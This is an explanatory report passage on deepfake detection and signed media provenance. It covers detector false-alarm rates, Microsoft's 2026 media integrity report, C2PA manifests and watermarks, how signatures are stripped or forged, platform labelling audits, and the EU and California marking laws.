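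Detectors can become very good at identifying older deepfakes and still miss many newer ones. Miyachi and Uys, who were assessing their own product, reported that it detected 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 when the cut-off was set so that it flagged only 1% of authentic videos. Their detector for videos of faces had an AUC of 94.7% on data from the 2020 challenge.

### When most clips are authentic

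When fakes are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 clips are fake and a detector is right 95% of the time on both fake and authentic clips. It flags 95 fakes and 495 authentic clips, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. If one clip in a thousand were fake, that share would be under 2%.

Test sets usually contain a far larger share of fakes, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Dolhansky and colleagues proposed a correction:

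weighted precision = TP / (TP + α·FP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags in the test, and FP is the number of authentic clips it flags. The factor α is the number of authentic clips per fake in real use, divided by the same ratio in the test. In a test with 100 fakes and 100 authentic clips, the detector above would flag 95 fakes and 5 authentic clips, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. The 10,000 clips contain 99 authentic ones for every fake, so α is 99 and the weighted precision is 95 / (95 + 99 × 5), or 16% again.

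Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one in a million online videos might be deepfakes. If the rate were one in a million, the same detector would raise more than 50,000 false alarms for every deepfake it correctly flagged.

A stricter cut-off has limited benefit. With the error rates that Miyachi and Uys reported at their strict setting, a detector would catch 24 of the 100 fakes, miss the other 76, and wrongly flag 99 authentic clips. About 20% of its alarms would be correct.

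Clean results look far more reliable. The 95% detector clears 9,410 clips, of which 9,405 are authentic. An editor who checked a few hundred of these would probably find no mistakes and might stop checking, and then nobody would catch the five fakes.

### Microsoft's advice in 2026

Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) warns that the better a detector performs, the more people believe it, so the fakes it misses can do the most harm. Horvitz, who co-wrote the 2020 announcement, is a co-author. Most of the report deals with signed provenance and watermarks, but one chapter covers detectors.

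In that chapter, Young and colleagues speculate that accuracy "could be in the ballpark of +95%" for images and videos from known generators when nobody has tried to fool the detector. Those two conditions exclude many of the cases a newsroom would worry about most. They base the estimate on work by Microsoft's AI for Good team, but give no test set and no separate rates for false positives and false negatives. Even so, the estimate is more than Burt and Horvitz offered in 2020. Young and colleagues add that audio is difficult and that images only partly generated by AI are harder to detect.

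Research has found that deliberate attacks cut the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on examples of one type of attack reduced that attack's success rate from 41% to 2%. The team expects such training to stop less sophisticated attackers but does not claim that any detector can be made fully reliable.

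Young and colleagues still want forensic experts to use detectors alongside other evidence, because experts know how detectors fail. They describe detection as a last resort for media without a usable signature or watermark, but as the main line of defence against people who make deceptive media with open-source or custom-built models. Those people have no reason to label their work, so detectors may be needed for many of the most harmful fakes.

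Microsoft has also continued its own detection research, working with Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS to build a test collection of more than 50,000 images, videos and audio files. The team generated all the files, so they do not replace tests on deepfakes that have circulated. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) presented the collection in July 2025. An article, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2026), followed in the journal IEEE Intelligent Systems in March 2026. Microsoft updated the collection that spring and does not allow developers to train on it. The project team also tries to record when each generator came out, which could help testers see whether a detector fails mainly on generators newer than its training data.

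Microsoft's advice on access to detectors has changed only partly since 2020. Young and colleagues recommend that providers give access only to trusted partners and limit how many queries they can make. RD2020 restricted its users in much the same way. Young and colleagues also advise providers to withhold confidence scores and return only "fake" or "real", because scores help an attacker work out how a detector behaves. Video Authenticator displayed its scores.

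Hiding the score makes a detector harder to probe, but honest users such as journalists can then no longer tell a borderline result from a near-certain one. The provider alone also sets the cut-off, and if it chooses badly, as TruthScan appears to have done for the images in VendorBench-100, users cannot notice or correct the mistake. An intermediary with its own analysts, as RD2020 had, could ease this problem by showing the scores to the analysts and giving newsrooms a written explanation instead.

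## Microsoft's turn to signed provenance

A detector estimates how likely a video is to be fake, while signed provenance lets a viewer check who signed the video and whether it has changed since. A signature either matches a file or does not, and checking it gets no harder as deepfakes become more convincing. But the check can't establish whether the video is truthful, so a viewer who learns that the BBC signed it still has to decide whether to trust the BBC.

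### One news video, from publisher to viewer

Suppose a broadcaster is about to publish a two-minute video report online. Its software first computes a hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020), an early Microsoft design for a provenance system, used SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number.

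The software puts the hash into a manifest, along with details such as who made the video, when, and with which tools. The broadcaster signs the manifest with a private key, a number that nobody else should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. A certificate ties the public key to the broadcaster's name, much as one does for a secure website. The software then attaches the signed manifest to the video.

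When somebody opens the video, their browser or video player looks for a manifest. It then checks that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate is on a trust list, as Young and colleagues explain in Microsoft's 2026 report. Finally, it computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

England and colleagues divided videos into chunks of a second or more and gave each chunk its own hash, so that checking a streamed video could begin before all of it had downloaded. With two-second chunks, the broadcaster's report has 60 hashes. If someone replaces the words spoken at 1:01, the 31st hash no longer matches, and the player can warn the viewer at that moment.

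| What happened to the video | Result of the check | What the viewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid signature, matching hash | The broadcaster signed this exact file |
| An editor trimmed it and signed a new manifest | Valid signature from the editor, matching hash, link to the original manifest | Who trimmed it, and which original they used |
| Someone altered it but left the old manifest attached | Hash does not match | This is not the file the broadcaster signed |
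| Someone removed the manifest | No signature to check | Nothing about its origin |

An honest edit passes verification only if the editor's software adds a new signed manifest. Otherwise the viewer sees the same mismatch that tampering would cause, because a hash shows that a file has changed but not how much. Even routine compression causes a mismatch. Distribution networks re-encode videos for different screens and connection speeds, so England and colleagues wanted each network to sign its own manifest with a pointer to the original. They warned that the pointer is trustworthy only if a trusted party has signed it, since a forger could otherwise name any source.

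A missing manifest proves very little, because most files have never had one. Young and colleagues expect that viewers may become more sceptical of unsigned media as signing spreads. That could hurt people who film human rights abuses but lack access to signing tools.

### From the 2019 prototype to the Content Integrity tools

Microsoft began its provenance work before it announced Video Authenticator. In a 2021 post for Microsoft, Horvitz traced the work to a meeting in Davos in early 2019, where the director of a major news organisation watched several deepfakes of political leaders and asked what could be done. Horvitz sketched a combination of watermarks, strong security and a record of permitted changes, then recruited specialists from Microsoft Research. They wanted a "glass-to-glass" system, in which the pixels on a viewer's screen faithfully represent the light that reached the camera.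 They had a first prototype in 2019, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*.

England and colleagues, including Horvitz, published the provenance design in January 2020 and called detection "destined to fail". Microsoft therefore had a prototype provenance system and a published argument for preferring it to detection before Burt and Horvitz introduced Video Authenticator that September. The company's later turn to provenance was a shift in emphasis rather than a change of mind prompted by the detector's disappointing results.

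Project Origin, which Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times set up in 2020, took the design to newsrooms. The four organizations had found a shared interest through a working group at the Partnership on AI. In their trial system, the publisher's signature and hash went into a shared ledger, where the viewer's browser could look them up. England and colleagues had proposed such a ledger so that media companies could govern the system together and outsiders could audit it.

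In February 2021, Microsoft and the BBC joined Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic in founding C2PA. C2PA drew on Project Origin and on the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led effort that helped creators claim authorship of their work. It later took over Project Origin's technical specification, as Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* recounts. Project Origin's news work moved to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body that now keeps a list of verified news publishers.

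Microsoft's Content Integrity tools grew out of a prototype that photographers in Ukraine used after the 2022 invasion to show that their pictures of damaged cultural sites were not deepfakes. Ho's *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI* described the finished suite in October 2024. Microsoft offered the signing application first to campaigns, election organisations and journalists, much the same groups that could get Video Authenticator, but anyone could use the web page and browser extension that checked signatures. A public checker carries less risk than a public detector because checking a signature does not help anyone forge one.

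By then Microsoft was also adding Content Credentials, C2PA's name for its signed manifests, to images from its own AI products, including Designer, Copilot and Paint. Other companies were doing the same or had promised to. In *Together*, Horvitz (2024) welcomed a decision by OpenAI, Meta and Google to adopt the standard, but warned that there was no single solution to deceptive content.

Labelling AI images is harder than signing news reports, as Project Origin set out to do, because people who spread deepfakes want the label removed. A fake without a label looks like any other unsigned file. Broadcasters want their signatures to survive, and viewers who find none on a supposed BBC report can look for the original on the BBC's website.

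### How signatures fail or mislead

Removing a manifest takes no skill. A screenshot does not preserve it, and some social media sites discard it when a user uploads a file. Someone can then attach a new manifest that records a different history for the file. The new signer cannot produce the original publisher's signature, but might obtain a certificate under a name that viewers mistake for the publisher's.

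A manifest that passes every check can still contain false claims, because the signature shows only that nobody has altered the claims since the signer made them. Young and colleagues mention people who add a false history to an old file, and users who paste AI-generated material into a picture without the editing software recording its origin. England and colleagues had anticipated dishonest manifests and included a copyright field, partly to give publishers a legal remedy against them.

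The reliability of signed provenance also depends on the device that signs the file. On an ordinary computer, the owner has administrator rights and can replace the program that writes the manifest. Special hardware can stop a thief from copying the private key, but it does little to stop another program on the same machine from using it. Young and colleagues therefore conclude that conventional offline devices cannot provide high-confidence provenance. Signing in a data centre is safer because the people who run the service control the software and want it to work properly.

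Phones are better protected than computers. Android and iOS can detect whether an owner has bypassed the system's restrictions, and can confirm that the signing program is unmodified. Some high-end cameras have secure chips, which basic models usually lack. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a certificate can indicate how secure the signing device is, but platforms have no agreed way to show this to viewers.

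Requiring an online service would exclude people in places with poor connections, including many who document conflicts. A named signature can also expose a photographer to retaliation. Microsoft Research is working on pseudonymous and anonymous signing, which would protect photographers but give viewers less information for judging whom to trust.

Young and colleagues focus most on "reversal attacks", which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. In one example, an attacker opens a real photograph in an AI editor and makes a trivial change. The editor correctly records that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform then shows only a label such as "AI-generated", viewers may dismiss a real event as fake. Showing the original image and marking the edited area would let them see how little had changed.

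In the opposite attack, the attacker removes the marks from an AI-generated image, perhaps by taking a screen capture, and signs the result with a stolen certificate, claiming that it came from a camera. The signature will pass until someone discovers the theft and the trust list is corrected. A third attack needs no certificate. Many cameras store the date in unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit to pass off a picture of an old disaster as new.

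### Linking the manifest to a watermark

Young and colleagues propose recovering missing manifests with an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the picture or sound that software can read. The watermark carries an identification number. When a file arrives without its manifest, a checker reads the number, retrieves a stored copy of the manifest and compares the hash in it with the file's own. England and colleagues included a similar watermark in the 2020 design.

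The researchers then examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints for media that an AI service had created and signed online, and only 20 gave high confidence. A fingerprint here is a hash that changes little after small edits, so it can find similar files but sometimes matches the wrong one.

In 16 of the 20 combinations, the file still has a valid manifest with a matching hash, so the checker does not need the watermark. The watermark matters only in the other four, where the attached manifest is missing or does not match but the stored one matches. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the total should not be read as a one-in-three success rate.

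Even then, the file's contents must exactly match what the service signed. If a platform removes the manifest and also compresses the video, the watermark may survive and lead to the right record, but the hashes will differ, so the checker cannot rule out a meaningful edit. Young and colleagues would withhold such low-confidence results from the general public and give them to forensic investigators, who can compare the file with other evidence. The remedy therefore works best when only the manifest has been removed, and much less well after the screenshots and compression that files often go through online.

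Attackers can also remove or forge watermarks. They can probe a public watermark reader just as they can a public detector, though using several watermarks or separate keys makes this harder. Young and colleagues still expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

A link cannot recover a provenance record that was never created. Someone who runs an open-source model on their own computer can produce a deepfake with no manifest or watermark. Authentic footage from older cameras also lacks both.

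### Adoption by cameras, generators and platforms

Signing has spread fastest among companies that make cameras and AI generators. Young and colleagues list the Google Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon among recent devices with C2PA built in. OpenAI and Google add C2PA data to AI-generated images. Microsoft says more than 6,000 members and affiliates support Content Credentials, although membership does not mean that a company's products keep or display the credentials.

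Social media platforms have been much slower. Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. Google and Meta, which own some of the largest platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

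In March 2026, a reporter ran a broader test for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, posting more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Pinterest each labelled 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since an October 2025 audit in which Indicator published 516 posts. A platform can read a manifest, add its own label and then discard the manifest, so these figures do not show that credentials now survive an upload.

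Some labels go missing because companies mark images differently. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta AI records an image's origin in an ordinary metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read. The platforms could easily read that field, but it is unsigned, so anyone could add or delete the information.

Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. His argument is persuasive for files that arrive with their manifests intact, since a platform could preserve and display those manifests, but it does not address files that lost them before upload.

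### Laws that require marks

Two major laws began to require marks or verification tools on 2 August 2026. One of them, the EU AI Act, requires providers to mark AI-generated media in a form that software can read. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission has assessed as adequate. Signatories promise to make their marks non-removable "to the best of their abilities", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

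California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same day, seven months later than first planned. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), its first rules required large AI providers to add hidden marks to generated media, let users add a visible label and offer a free public tool for checking content.

The state changed the law again less than two months later, when an amendment known as SB 1000 took effect on 30 September. It extended the act to providers of any size whose generators are publicly accessible in California. It also rewrote their duties on provenance and verification, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis notes that the June draft had renamed the required "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate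 because a tool that reads a company's own marks cannot identify AI-generated media from other sources.

Amendments from 2025 add further requirements. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data, preserve it where technically feasible and show it to users. Sites that host AI generators may not knowingly offer any that do not mark their output. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders must let users add provenance data. The rule for hosting sites could reduce the supply of open models that do not mark their output, but it does not apply to copies people have already downloaded.

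Other US states are following. Utah's provenance law covers content created after 6 May 2026, and Washington's takes effect on 1 February 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

Early compliance was poor. The publication Indicator worked with WITNESS to examine thirteen large providers for its August 2026 article, *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one company's tool identified all of the test images made with its own generator.

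Critics argue that the laws also require more than the technology can do. Young and colleagues object to California's requirement that marks be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Novices can remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove the best invisible ones. The law limited this duty to what was technically feasible, which weakens the objection, but the wording may still lead the public to expect marks that last.

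Young and colleagues' more serious warning is that a law requiring platforms to display any provenance data in a widely used format may lead them to show unsigned metadata that someone has altered. Such a law could fix many of the missing Meta AI labels, but it would also make false labels easier to plant. Young and colleagues want platforms to distinguish clearly between signed and unsigned information, and lawmakers to raise their demands only as the technology improves.

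Microsoft has an interest in lighter rules, since it sells AI generators and owns a platform that would have to display the marks. David Evan Harris, who helped write the California act, drew a different lesson from Indicator's March audit, saying that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The technical objections do not rebut his criticism, because most of the items in that audit came from well-known generators, and platforms had promised to label those generators' output.

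Hany Farid thought industry-wide adoption of Microsoft's framework would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public, though governments and other sophisticated actors could still get around it. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* includes his comment and reports that Horvitz made no commitment when MIT Technology Review asked whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations. The company replied in a written statement that its development teams would act on the findings.
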